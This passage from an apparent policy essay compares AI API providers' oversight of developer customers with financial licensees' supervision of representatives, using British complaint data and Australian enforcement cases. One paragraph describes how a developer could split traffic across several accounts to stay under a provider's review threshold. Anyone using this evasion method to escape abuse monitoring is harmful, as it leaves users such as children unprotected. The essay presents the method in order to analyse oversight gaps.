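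Sending the warnings to the customer makes sense for a bank, where the culprit is probably a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, and the security team wants to catch him. It would make much less sense for a toymaker, because if the toymaker's own system prompt is the problem, the warning goes to the person who wrote it. Similarly, RI would have learned very little if the reviewers had sent their reports on Doyle's files only to Doyle.

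A customer may also be monitored less for reasons unrelated to secrecy. An Australian toymaker that wants OpenAI to store its data in Australia must first get approval for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. Requiring companies to keep data in the country may therefore conflict with regulators' aim of having API providers supervise their customers.

**Sale through cloud companies.** When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through one of the two ways Google sells it, the cloud company handles their data instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to the most capable models there, but the stored conversations stay with Amazon or Google. Microsoft has handled abuse on its Azure OpenAI service itself. Its employees reviewed flagged content, except for customers approved for modified monitoring, and Microsoft would email a customer it found abusing the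 service, usually with a chance to explain or fix the problem.

Anthropic's usage policy applies to all these customers, but Anthropic has to rely on the cloud company for much of what it knows about them. The cloud company has the account, the payment details and the logs, so it is the better supervisor for an ordinary toymaker. But it may know much less than Anthropic about how the model misbehaves, so the two companies would have to share what they know.

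A developer can avoid review by splitting its traffic over several accounts. Suppose a provider reviews any account that gets ten serious flags in a week. A developer with five accounts can collect 40 flags a week, eight on each, and never be reviewed. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, and a provider can look for accounts that share a payment card or an identical system prompt. It can't look for matching accounts at other companies, because each company sees only the requests sent to it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator that used more than one company's model.

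**Models that run on the customer's machines.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. A toymaker who runs a model this way sends nothing to its developer, so the developer has no logs or classifier scores. The developer may have attached a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has no way to learn who is breaking it.

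If the toymaker rents an open model from a hosting company, that company runs the model and sells access to it, so it is an API provider and a duty to supervise could apply to it. The gap is limited to those who run the model themselves. Doing so requires some skill and equipment, which would deter some toymakers, but it takes less of both as smaller models improve.

A strict duty on API providers would give developers a reason to switch to models they can download and run themselves. Careful developers might stay with a provider for the help, while those who expected to fail a review would have the most to gain by leaving. An adviser who left her licensee would need her own licence, but a toymaker could leave an API provider by downloading a model.

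### Harm that no single conversation shows

Some harm is visible in a single exchange, such as when the system prompt says that the users are small children and the bear explains how to light a match. Classifiers are fairly well suited to detecting such harm, and they work even under zero data retention.

Other harm is visible only across many exchanges. Suppose a recruitment app asks a model to score CVs, and applicants over 50 average 58 out of 100 while younger ones with similar experience average 66. A reviewer could find any one score reasonable and would see the gap only by comparing thousands of them. The provider might be better able to detect it than any one employer, because it processes CVs for many of them, but it would have to keep the CVs and work out each applicant's age. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar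 problem with hacking, where requests that each look like ordinary research can together suggest an attack.

This is harder when harm builds up slowly. A toy bear might tell a lonely child every evening that it is her best friend and that she doesn't need the others at school. One such remark looks like clumsy comfort, but six months of them look like something her parents should know about. By then, a provider that keeps logs for 30 days has only the last month of conversations.

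Anthropic's reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material suggest that some kinds of abuse are much easier to detect than others. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching images against a list of known ones, and 2,018 from a classifier that spots new ones. Only 193 were for grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child in imminent danger, which usually can't be recognised without understanding the whole conversation. These cases may be rarer among Claude's users. I suspect that much of the gap reflects how hard they are to detect, though the figures can't confirm this.

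The last kind of harm comes from the product's design, and evidence of it may never reach the provider's servers. A bear might have no off switch for parents, or a microphone that records all day. A medicines app might display an answer in large type and the warning in small grey letters underneath. An investment app might show the model's balanced summary next to a flashing "Buy now" button. A provider with a perfect record of every word could still miss all of this. As with RM Capital's referral fees, the supervisor needs a different check, in this case an inspection of the product.

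### Does the provider see more than a licensee?

An API provider with ordinary logging can monitor its model more fully than a licensee can monitor its representatives. Dana's supervisor reads some of her emails but never hears what she says to a customer at lunch, and RI reviewed five of Doyle's files at a time. The provider has the complete text of what its model told every user in the past month, and can search it by computer in minutes.

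I think this is right as far as it goes, and it defeats the argument that providers have too many customers to supervise any of them. A provider with 100,000 developers doesn't need a human supervisor for each one if software can read everything and refer the worst cases to people. This would also make it hard for a provider to plead ignorance of something plainly visible in its own logs for months.

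But the comparison overstates how much the provider can know. Even if it has every word, it may not know what kind of product it is judging, and it usually can't check the record against the outside world, as a licensee can by phoning a client or visiting the office.

A provider is better placed than most licensees to catch bad answers, but worse placed to catch bad products. Copying the financial rules would demand too little of providers when they review answers, since sampling a few files makes no sense for a company that can search them all. It would also demand too much of them when they check products, unless developers had to describe their products and let providers test them.

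### The cost to users' privacy

Closer supervision means that strangers read more conversations, and most of the people in them have done nothing wrong. If reviewers read 20 conversations from each flagged application in the example with one million applications, they would read about 200,000 conversations from innocent applications to find 950 guilty applications. Checking only the children's products would reduce the 200,000 to about 1,900, but many of those conversations would involve children.

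People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A financial client knows that her adviser works under a larger firm that may read her file, but an app's user may never have heard of the API provider that may read her conversations. OpenAI may also share flagged content with outside contractors, who keep samples of it while they review it. Stored conversations can also leak, and courts and police can demand them.

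Providers can reduce these risks. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it stores for its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag. A log the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. This protects people from employees who might snoop, but it doesn't help much if the company widens the reasons for looking.

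Protecting children can also conflict with protecting their privacy. Knowing that a user is four would help the provider protect her, but the surest way to find out is to collect more information about her. A provider that asked every app to send its users' ages would end up with a large file on children, which would attract thieves. It would be better to record that the product is for small children and leave each child anonymous.

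A provider can do much useful supervision without reading private conversations. Developers write the system prompts, so a provider can read them without learning anything about users, although some developers will regard theirs as trade secrets. The provider can also check billing records, which contain no conversations. To find out how a toy bear talks to children, it can buy one, pose as a four-year-old, and ask about the berries.

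## Evidence on whether licensees supervise well

An API provider that can search every conversation still has to act on what it finds, which may mean losing a customer. Licensees have faced the same choice for decades. The best figures on how well they supervise come from Britain and the United States, and two Australian cases show in more detail what can go wrong inside a firm.

### British complaints before and after the 2022 rules

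When the FCA proposed tougher rules in 2021, it said licensees generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than firms without representatives. The rules took effect in December 2022. The FCA measures their effect by comparing complaints per £1 million of regulated revenue at the two kinds of firm.

| Sector | Year | Firms without representatives | Licensees with representatives | Licensees compared with the others |
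|---|---|---|---|---|
| General insurance | 2020 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 25% more |
| General insurance | 2024 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 19% fewer |
| Mortgages | 2020 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 44% more |
| Mortgages | 2024 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4% fewer |
| Investment advice | 2020 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 44% more |
| Investment advice | 2024 | 1.4 | 7.9 | more than five times as many |

Licensees in insurance and mortgages used to attract more complaints than other firms and now attract slightly fewer. The timing fits the new rules quite well, since complaints about insurance licensees fell from 111.6 per £1 million in 2022 to 70.3 in 2023, the first full year under the rules. Licensees in investment advice have got much worse.

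These figures compare the same two groups at different times, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The FCA applied the rules to every licensee at once, so no similar licensees stayed under the old rules for comparison. Firms without representatives are a rough substitute, but they differ from licensees in size and in what they sell. Other changes also affected both groups, such as the FCA's introduction in July 2023 of its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for ordinary customers.

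The result also depends on the starting year. Insurance licensees had 25% more complaints than other firms in 2020 but 111% more in 2021, so the rules look much more effective if the comparison starts in 2021. The FCA puts the starting gap at about 70%, close to the average of the two years.

An average can also improve because the worst firms leave. In 2024 at least 32 licensees applied to restrict their activities after the FCA intervened. If those firms had attracted many complaints, the average would fall even if no remaining licensee supervised any better. Clients would still be better off, but because of the FCA's supervision of licensees rather than the licensees' supervision of representatives.

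Small licensees still get more complaints relative to revenue than small firms without representatives. Among insurance firms with revenue under £200,000, licensees had 864 complaints per £1 million of revenue in 2024, compared with 45 for firms without representatives. The licensees' figure was 743 in 2020 and 77 in 2022, so a few firms with many complaints probably have a large effect on it. But small licensees also had higher complaint rates in mortgages (5.5 against 1.9) and investment advice (19.5 against 3.7).

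The FCA doesn't say why. I suspect the cost of compliance staff explains much of it. A compliance officer who costs £50,000 a year takes up 25% of a firm's revenue if it earns £200,000, but 1% if it earns £5 million. A small licensee is therefore more likely to leave supervision to an owner who is also selling. The FCA attributes most of the improvement in insurance and mortgages to licensees with higher revenues.

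Among mortgage firms with revenue above £5 million, complaints about licensees fell from 8.7 to 4.7, while complaints about firms without representatives rose from 3.2 to 14.6. Large licensees therefore look good partly because large firms without representatives got much worse.

The FCA thinks a rise in complaints about ongoing advice likely caused the increase for investment advisers. A client with a £300,000 pension might pay 0.5% of it, or £1,500, every year for a regular review that the adviser never does. In February 2024 St James's Place, a large wealth manager whose advisers are appointed representatives, set aside £426 million mainly to refund clients in this position. The FCA doesn't name any firm, but a few cases of that size could account for much of the increase, which came mostly from the largest licensees.

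Those complaints may concern reviews that advisers missed years before the new rules, so the 2024 figure is a poor measure of supervision in 2024. It still reflects badly on the licensees, because a missed annual review is one of the easiest failures to detect and the licensee usually took a share of the fee.

The FCA has also asked licensees whether oversight in their sector has improved. In 2022/23, 56% said yes, and in 2024/25, 60% did, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Only 1% thought it had got worse. Licensees were judging their own work, so I wouldn't put much weight on their answers.

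### American advisers with misconduct records

In the best-known American study, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used public BrokerCheck records to follow about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a customer had won or settled a complaint against him, a regulator had penalised him, or his firm had dismissed him over an allegation. They excluded pending complaints and those the adviser had defeated.

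About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. The share ranged from under 1% at some firms to almost 20% at some large ones. It was higher at firms that sell to the public than at those that deal with institutions, and misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people and fewer graduates.

About a third of advisers with a record of misconduct had offended more than once, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Firms did punish misconduct, and about half of those caught lost their jobs. But 44% of the ones who left found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to pay less and already employ more people with records.

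Past offenders commit misconduct at five times the average rate, but their risk in any one year is still low. About 0.6% of advisers acquired a new misconduct record in a typical year, so the rate for past offenders was about 3%. A firm that refused to hire 100 of them would turn away about 97 who would have done nothing wrong in the next year. Past offenders are 7% of advisers, so if no firm employed them, total misconduct would fall by roughly a third. People with clean records commit the rest, and only ordinary supervision can catch them.

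Brokerage firms object that a settlement doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a firm may pay a few thousand dollars to avoid a more expensive dispute. This is a fair point about individual advisers, although the median settlement in the study was $40,000. The objection doesn't easily explain why some firms have twenty times the rate of others.

Other research suggests that the records understate the problem. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that advisers who had persuaded arbitrators to delete a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct afterwards, so many of the deleted complaints were probably justified. FINRA made deletion harder in 2023.

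Misconduct also seems to spread within firms. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham studied mergers, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. This makes the study closer to an experiment than the comparisons above. An adviser was 37% more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues included someone with a record of it. A licensee that keeps an offender may therefore soon see misconduct by its other advisers.

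Licensees could avoid appointing some of these people by checking references with their previous employers. Australia requires these checks, but ASIC's *Financial advice update* (2026) warned in September that recent breach reports showed licensees appointing advisers without completing them.

### Messages that firms couldn't read

In December 2021 JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted that its employees had discussed business on WhatsApp, text messages and personal email for years. The rules required the firm to keep those messages, but it had kept almost none of them. The employees included managing directors and supervisors who were responsible for preventing the practice. JPMorgan paid $200 million in total to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

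The SEC and the CFTC then pursued other Wall Street firms. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion, and the CFTC imposed $710 million in penalties on 11 institutions. By early 2025, the SEC had penalised more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion, and the CFTC's penalties exceeded $1 billion.

Most of the staff involved probably used WhatsApp because it was quicker and their clients preferred it, not to hide anything. But their supervisors were reading an incomplete record without knowing how much was missing, and nobody can now say how much misconduct they would have found in the missing messages. The number of firms caught suggests that using WhatsApp this way was normal at large, well-funded licensees, despite their detailed written rules against it.

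The SEC's attitude has since changed. In September 2024 two of its commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticised the cases for demanding perfection that no firm could achieve. The large group settlements stopped after the change of administration in January 2025, and the SEC's new leadership has criticised them for punishing poor record-keeping without showing that investors had lost money. Firms must still keep the messages. I think the critics are right that the penalties were out of proportion to any proven harm, but harm is hard to prove when records are missing.

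### Lanterne, a licensee with one full-time employee

Lanterne Fund Services was a licensee for hire. It charged others to operate under its licence and gave no financial advice itself. The Federal Court judgment on its failures, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Lanterne Fund Services Pty Limited* (McEvoy, 2024), describes a firm with up to 69 corporate representatives between March 2019 and October 2021, and up to about 205 individuals working under them. They managed almost A$1.7 billion of clients' money, in businesses that included farmland, biotechnology, energy trading and digital assets.

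Peter Cozens was Lanterne's sole director, chief executive and only full-time employee. A second manager appeared on the licence but did no work. Cozens had no formal qualifications, and ASIC had accepted him based on a written account of his experience. If he had worked 1,900 hours a year and only supervised, he would have had about 28 hours for each company. But he also ran the whole business and, for part of the time, held a similar position at three other firms.

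Lanterne did some checks before appointing a company as a representative. It interviewed someone from the company and obtained identity documents, references, and police and bankruptcy checks on the directors. But it didn't verify their education or experience, and some of the companies were so new that there was nothing to investigate. Once appointed, each company sent in a standard form every month to confirm that it had obeyed the rules and to list any exceptions, but Lanterne had no process for recording the exceptions or following them up. Its compliance manual was out of date and didn't describe its own business, and it kept its records on paper until September 2020.

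A monthly form is useful if somebody reads it and sometimes checks whether it is true. Otherwise, dishonest companies will leave out their mistakes, and nobody will act on the ones that honest companies report. Most API providers have something similar, but developers usually tick a box to accept the usage policy once instead of every month.

Lanterne typically charged each company A$5,000 to join and up to A$3,000 a month. In 2021 it reported revenue of A$1.73 million and a pre-tax profit of A$1.72 million, though some of the profit came from other sources. The judge said Lanterne had been content to take the fees but unwilling to spend some of them on compliance.

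Lanterne admitted the breaches, so the argument was about the penalty. ASIC asked for A$1.5 million. Lanterne suggested A$150,000, which the judge called "little more than derisory". The judge set the penalty at A$1.25 million, out of a theoretical maximum of A$52.5 million. Lanterne also had to pay for an independent expert to review its systems, and then carry out the expert's recommendations. The penalty was less than Lanterne's profit for 2021 alone, so a licensee that expected regulators to catch it only some of the time could still profit from similar breaches.

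There was no evidence that any client had lost money, and Lanterne argued that this showed its informal approach had worked. The judge didn't accept that the absence of evidence removed the risk, and Lanterne's argument was weak because it had no audits that could have revealed a loss. Its representatives also served what ASIC (2024) calls wholesale customers, mainly professional and wealthy investors, who are better able than most to protect their own interests.

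### InterPrac and the surge in business

Lanterne did not monitor its representatives, whereas ASIC alleges that InterPrac Financial Planning did, saw a problem and let it continue. InterPrac denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegations, which cover 2021 to 2025.

InterPrac had 308 individual representatives and 226 corporate ones in June 2024. ASIC's *Statement of Claim* (2026) alleges that InterPrac's compliance team consisted of a head and three or four managers. Two of the corporate representatives were Venture Egg, run by Ferras Merhi, and a firm run by Rhys Reilly. According to ASIC (2025), the two advised about 6,843 clients to put about A$677 million of their retirement savings into two funds, Shield and First Guardian, which have both collapsed. The average was almost A$100,000 per client.

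InterPrac allegedly approved any fund that an outside research company rated highly enough. The funds' managers had paid for the ratings. ASIC says nobody at InterPrac read either fund's disclosure documents until July 2023, after the regulator had written to express concern.

Every month InterPrac received a report on how much each representative was earning. Venture Egg's monthly revenue rose from about A$117,000 in January 2022 to A$546,000 in May. InterPrac noticed the increase in June and reviewed 12 client files. ASIC says the review found that an unlicensed sales company was collecting the clients' information, that the advice was "cookie cutter", and that the fees were extraordinarily high.

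InterPrac then required Venture Egg to submit every piece of advice for approval. RI Advice had tried this with Doyle, and ASIC alleges that it failed in the same way at InterPrac. In the next six weeks, Venture Egg submitted three documents and advised 75 clients to invest in Shield, according to Professional Planner's *Court docs lay bare how InterPrac failed Shield, First Guardian clients*. InterPrac's staff asked Merhi for a list of the business he had done without approval, but ASIC alleges that they neither enforced the rule nor punished him for ignoring it.

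By April 2023 Venture Egg's revenue was A$1.7 million a month, four times what it had been in February. InterPrac kept reviewing small batches of files, and ASIC gives examples in which the adviser chose the files. In May 2023 InterPrac reviewed ten files from the two firms. In half of them, all of the client's retirement savings went into Shield. The reviewers allegedly criticised the paperwork without asking whether Shield was a suitable investment. Projections in a later batch had clients' money growing by 14.18% a year, which would double it in a little over five years.

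ASIC also alleges that from January 2023 one of Merhi's companies paid InterPrac's head of compliance A$5,500 a month for consulting, and that he told colleagues the chief executive had agreed to it. In July 2023 InterPrac told its advisers to stop putting new money into both funds, but it allegedly didn't check whether they had. Over the next two months about 1,389 more clients of the two firms invested at least A$67 million in First Guardian, and others continued to invest in Shield. InterPrac lifted the ban on First Guardian in September, after Merhi asked it to.

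In June 2024 Merhi told InterPrac that companies linked to First Guardian had paid one of his companies A$19.2 million, but he remained an InterPrac representative for almost another year. ASIC says InterPrac was receiving numerous complaints by September 2024, three years after some of the advice. A regulator that relied on complaint figures would therefore have learned of the problem too late to prevent most of it, although the monthly revenue reports had shown the problem in 2022.

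InterPrac promised to defend the case "vigorously". Professional Planner's *InterPrac denies wrongdoing as ASIC sues over Shield, First Guardian involvement* reports that the company blamed the failure of the funds and argued that it had met all its legal obligations. That may be part of its defence, since an adviser can't always detect a bad fund and one of the two had a rating that the research company described as favourable, but it is a weaker answer to the allegations about unapproved advice and the ignored ban.

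The next hearing, on 9 April 2027, is procedural. ASIC (2026) has banned InterPrac's former chief executive, Garry Crole, from running a financial services business for ten years from September 2026. It found that he had known of serious concerns about the two firms' methods and hadn't responded adequately. ASIC made this decision itself, and Crole can ask a tribunal to review it.

InterPrac's parent company, Sequoia, agreed in March 2026 to sell it for A$50,000. ASIC (2026) asked a court to appoint a receiver to investigate because the sale might have left less money for InterPrac's creditors, including its representatives' clients. ASIC dropped the case in July, after the companies gave undertakings about a guarantee of InterPrac's debts. *Sequoia gives InterPrac sale a second shot* (Bavin, 2026) reports that Sequoia began looking for a buyer again in August.

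A regulator chose to bring the Lanterne and InterPrac cases, so they can't show how common such failures are. They are more useful for understanding why a licensee might do nothing even when it has the information and the power to act.

### Would an API provider have the same incentives?

Many licensees take a share of what their representatives earn. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a licensee would have made about A$20,000 from Venture Egg in February 2023 and A$86,000 in April. The surge ought to have worried the licensee's compliance team, but the licensee would also have had a financial reason to welcome it.

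Most API providers charge by the amount of text their models process. Suppose two companies offer chatbot companions to teenagers. One ends the conversation after 20 minutes, and the other encourages users to stay for three hours. The second app brings the provider at least nine times as much revenue per user, and probably more, because each message costs more as a conversation gets longer. The provider may not want this, but its sales staff will see a fast-growing customer, and somebody else will have to argue for finding out why it is growing.

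A flat fee wouldn't solve the problem. Lanterne charged its representatives the same however much business they did, so it had no reason to want any of them to grow recklessly, but it did have a reason to sign up as many as possible and spend as little as possible on each. A provider that charged every developer $20 a month would have the same incentives.

Suppose a provider makes a profit of $120,000 a year from a developer, and the provider's reviewer thinks the developer's app has a 10% chance each year of seriously hurting someone. Whether it is profitable to keep the customer depends on the law.

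- If the provider owes nothing and expects only $200,000 of bad publicity, the risk costs it $20,000 a year, so it keeps the customer.
- If it has breached a duty to supervise and faces a $1 million penalty, but the regulator finds out about only half of such cases, the risk costs it another $50,000. It still keeps the customer.
- If the conduct is attributed to the provider and it must pay the victim $2 million, the risk costs $200,000 on top of the publicity. It now has to make the developer fix the app, or close the account.

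These figures are invented, and a careful company wouldn't decide by arithmetic alone. But penalties on the scale of Lanterne's would often leave the second provider better off doing nothing. Attribution works better here because the provider's liability rises with the harm. An app with ten times the users earns the provider ten times as much, but if it also does ten times the damage, the provider owes ten times as much, so it gains nothing by being lenient with its biggest customers.

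API providers have some advantages over InterPrac. A large provider can usually afford to lose any single small customer, and it is well known enough for a scandal to hurt it. OpenAI cut off FoloToy within days of the bad publicity. It is harder to discipline a customer that accounts for several per cent of the provider's revenue, and outsiders rarely learn how a provider treats such a customer unless the two have a dispute.

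Staffing appears to be a bigger problem for providers than for licensees. InterPrac had roughly 60 individual representatives for each member of its compliance team. At the same ratio, the provider in the earlier example, with 100,000 developers, would need more than 1,600 reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $160 million a year, against revenue of $24 million. Reviewing only the 1,000 developers who make products for children would take 17 people and $1.7 million, about 7% of revenue. That is affordable, but it would only match the staffing of a firm whose supervision ASIC considers inadequate.

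A provider's logs may also be incomplete. A developer may send some of its traffic to another company's model for innocent reasons, much as bankers used WhatsApp because their clients did. The first provider's logs can then look clean even though the app's worst conversations went to the other model. The provider could at least ask the developer for an explanation when an app's traffic drops while its user numbers grow.

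Reviewers also need some independence from the people who profit from the accounts under review. FINRA's rules don't generally let a salesperson set her supervisor's pay, and the alleged payments to InterPrac's head of compliance illustrate the risk. An API provider could have its reviewers report to someone with no sales target, let them restrict an account without an account manager's approval, and record every case when a senior executive overrules them. A regulator could ask for that record, which would be short and concern the most valuable customers.

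Even a provider that did all this would be competing with others that didn't. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that advisers dismissed for misconduct tend to move to firms that already employ more advisers with misconduct records. Developers could sort themselves in the same way. If careful providers remove the developers that cause trouble, those developers will move to whichever provider or reseller checks its customers least, and that company will earn more from them.

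## Who pays when supervision fails

The provider or reseller that checks its customers least may also be the one least able to pay when those customers hurt somebody. Finance has had this problem for decades. A client can prove that a licensee is responsible for a representative's conduct and still get almost nothing because the licensee has run out of money.

### Where the money comes from

Suppose the Leeds adviser persuades a client to put £200,000 into a worthless bond. She is the obvious person to pay, but she may not have the money, and the companies that representatives trade through often don't have it either. In March 2026 an Australian court ordered Venture Egg, the representative at the centre of ASIC's case against InterPrac, to be wound up, according to Professional Planner's *Court winds up Shield, First Guardian-linked advice practices* (2026).

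The licensee is next in line to pay. Regulators make it hold capital, but usually not much. A small British advisory firm must generally hold £20,000 or 5% of its yearly investment income, whichever is higher. A firm with £1 million of such income needs £50,000, a quarter of what this one client lost.

Professional indemnity insurance is supposed to cover the bigger claims. The law firm RPC notes that FCA rules require a licensee's policy to cover current and former representatives. In Australia, ASIC generally expects small licensees to have at least A$2 million of cover and larger ones to have more.

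Cover of A$2 million is plenty if one adviser makes one mistake. But suppose an adviser puts the savings of 60 clients, A$100,000 each, into a fund that collapses, and they lose all A$6 million. Even if the insurer pays the full A$2 million, the licensee has to find the other A$4 million. If it can't, it goes into liquidation and the clients become creditors. These policies also usually cover only claims made while the policy is running, so a client who discovers her loss a year after the licensee stopped paying premiums may have no insurer to pay her claim.

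Insurers sometimes dispute whether they owe cover. Insurance Business' *Ticked 'no problems' on proposal* (2026) reports that an Australian financial planner failed to have his insurer's defence thrown out, so a trial will consider whether he misrepresented his position when he applied. A planner's clients can lose the insurance money because of an application form they never see.

An ombudsman can decide, without the expense of a court case, that the licensee owes the client, but it doesn't supply the money. Australia's ombudsman, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), makes decisions that bind the firm once the client accepts them. Professional Planner's *Name and shame AFCA determination wrongdoers* (2025) reported that 64 firms failed to comply at least once in the year to March 2025. In October 2026 AFCA named such firms for the first time. It listed 15, one of which had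 ignored 485 decisions, according to Insurance Business' *485 strikes and counting* (2026). A firm may fail to comply because it refuses to pay or because it can't, and the client goes unpaid either way.

The last source is an industry compensation fund, which collects levies from the firms still in business. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays up to £85,000 for most investment claims, so the Leeds client would still be £115,000 short. The American equivalent for broker-dealers replaces cash and securities that go missing when a firm fails, but it doesn't cover losses from bad advice.

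### Complaints the British ombudsman has to drop

In Britain, when a representative goes beyond the business the firm accepted responsibility for, the ombudsman usually has to drop the client's complaint, and the client can only sue. HM Treasury concedes that this happens in few cases but calls it unfair, because clients are very unlikely to expect it.

Under the 2026 proposal, the ombudsman would bring the representative into the case whenever the licensee disputed its responsibility. If the ombudsman found the licensee responsible, the licensee would pay as it does now. If not, the client could ask the ombudsman to consider the complaint against the representative, who could face the same kinds of award as a licensed firm. The change would apply only to conduct after a future date, so it wouldn't help anyone who has already lost money.

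The Treasury points out that many representatives are small and might not be able to pay a large award. If an award bankrupted a representative, the client could turn to the compensation scheme. The scheme can already pay for the conduct of a failed representative who acted outside the accepted business, provided the client has a valid legal claim against the representative. So for many clients, the reform would mainly be a cheaper way to reach the scheme, which limits what it pays.

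The Treasury doesn't expect this to add much to the scheme's costs, because the number of such cases is very small and has been falling. But it made that forecast in February 2026, two months before the Supreme Court's decision in *Kession*. If more licensees now exclude retail clients, more clients will have a claim against only the representative.

### Shield and First Guardian

Most of the money recovered so far after the collapse of Australia's Shield and First Guardian funds has come from two companies that didn't license the clients' advisers. About 5,800 people put A$480 million into Shield, and about 6,000 put A$446 million into First Guardian, according to Professional Planner's *Calls for new funding streams as FY27 CSLR advice levy hits $190.3m* (2026).

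Macquarie and Netwealth ran the pension platforms through which many clients bought the funds. Macquarie paid about A$321 million to clients who invested in Shield. Netwealth paid more than A$100 million to over 1,000 clients of First Guardian, according to ASIC's *Federal Court declares Netwealth contravened the Corporations Act* (2026). Both companies admitted their own failings and agreed with ASIC to compensate their customers. Together they have returned about 45% of the money invested in the two funds. ASIC is suing two other platform trustees, Equity Trustees and Diversa, for compensation.

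The funds themselves are unlikely to return much. ASIC's *First Guardian Master Fund* reports that the liquidators think there will probably be a substantial shortfall. One of their settlements would recover A$2.9 million of about A$37 million claimed, or 8 cents in the dollar, according to Netwealth's *Liquidators update* (2026).

Of the five licensees whose advisers recommended the funds, only InterPrac is still operating, and the other four are in liquidation. At the end of May 2026, AFCA had 1,322 complaints against InterPrac and 1,127 against the other four, according to Iress' *Where next with the CSLR* (2026), which gives the view of the advisers' professional association.

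One client moved their pension into Shield on an InterPrac adviser's recommendation. AFCA calculated that the advice had left them A$423,535 worse off, with A$301,034 in lost capital and A$122,501 in growth they would have earned in the old fund. Macquarie had already paid A$304,604, so AFCA ordered InterPrac to pay the remaining A$118,931, and InterPrac said it would (Professional Planner's *InterPrac ignored warnings in Shield PDS* (2026)).

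Professional Planner's *InterPrac delays paying out Shield, First Guardian investors amid AFCA dispute* (2026) reports that by May InterPrac was delaying payment of other decisions and suing AFCA. InterPrac objects that AFCA can't divide the blame between the licensee, the platforms and the fund managers. AFCA says the adviser is the client's gatekeeper and has to investigate a product independently. InterPrac is reasonable to say that several companies were at fault, but if a client had to collect a share from each of them, she would lose the share of every company that had become insolvent. InterPrac also made one of the investors, Melinda Kee, a party to the lawsuit, so after winning her case through a free service she had to deal with the Federal Court.

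### Paying for the fund

When a licensee doesn't pay an AFCA decision, an eligible client can apply to the Compensation Scheme of Last Resort, which pays up to A$150,000 per claim. ASIC must then cancel the licence. For example, AFCA ruled against the licensee Australian Fiduciaries on 30 January 2026, the scheme paid A$150,000 on 12 June, and ASIC cancelled the licence on 2 July (ASIC, 2026). The licensee was already in liquidation by then, so the cancellation did little to punish it.

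Had the Shield client received nothing from Macquarie, and had their licensee been insolvent, A$150,000 would have covered about 35% of the loss.

Four groups of firms fund the scheme: financial advisers, lenders, credit brokers and securities dealers. Each group pays for the claims it causes, up to A$20 million a year. For 2026–27, the levy on an advice firm is A$100 plus A$1,312 per adviser, according to ASIC's *CSLR annual levy*. If a group's claims exceed A$20 million, the minister can impose a special levy on other parts of the industry. The special levy for 2025–26 spread A$47.3 million over 23 groups, including 22 margin lenders that owed A$1,042 in total (ASIC's *CSLR special levy*).

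The scheme expects to need A$198.1 million for 2026–27, including A$190.3 million for bad financial advice. The advice portion is A$170.3 million over the advisers' limit. If Australia's roughly 15,000 advisers had to cover the excess alone, it would cost them more than A$11,000 each, though hardly any of them contributed to the losses. The scheme can't pay claims until it has collected the levies, and it doesn't expect the extra money before June 2027. The whole scheme is also limited to A$250 million a year. InterPrac's insolvency could add about A$100 million of claims, which would exceed that limit if they all fell in the same year.

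The government responded in August 2026 with the reforms in the Australian Treasury's *Protecting Consumers and the Promise of Superannuation in an Evolving Financial Ecosystem* (2026). These will divide special levies among industries in stages, through a "waterfall". In the version the government consulted on, advisers would pay the first A$20 million of a special levy for bad advice, then industries connected to the failure would pay up to A$40 million each, and then other consumer-facing industries would pay up to A$30 million each. The scheme will also get wider powers to recover money from others.

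The government will also stop the scheme from paying for missed growth on complaints made after 30 June 2027. According to Professional Planner's *Qualified support for Mulino reforms as industry sweats on the detail* (2026), consumer groups think this weakens the scheme, while the industry welcomed it. The A$118,931 that AFCA ordered InterPrac to pay was all missed growth. If InterPrac had been insolvent, the scheme could have paid the whole sum under the present rules but would pay nothing under the new ones. The advisers who fund the scheme can fairly say they did nothing wrong, but the client was not at fault either.

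### Toymakers, API providers and their insurers

Like a small representative, the toymaker may have a few hundred thousand dollars, and no regulator makes it hold capital. A large API provider is much richer than most licensees. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. But no financial regulator sets capital or insurance requirements for API providers either, and a small reseller could fail as easily as a small licensee.

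Contracts mostly move the cost towards the party less able to bear it. In their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property. They make no similar promise about a child hurt by a toy. Customers, in turn, agree to cover the provider's losses if someone sues over the customer's breach of the rules or, in OpenAI's case, over the customer's application. The provider's liability to the customer is generally limited to about a year's fees.

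Suppose a toymaker spent A$10,000 on the API last year, and a fault in the model injures a child. If the toymaker has to pay A$5 million, it can probably recover no more than A$10,000 from the provider under the contract. If the provider has to pay, it may be able to claim the whole A$5 million from the toymaker, though it will collect only what the toymaker has. A licensee usually has its representatives agree to reimburse it too, but in exchange it takes responsibility to their clients for what they do. The API provider gets a similar promise but in most places has not accepted that responsibility.

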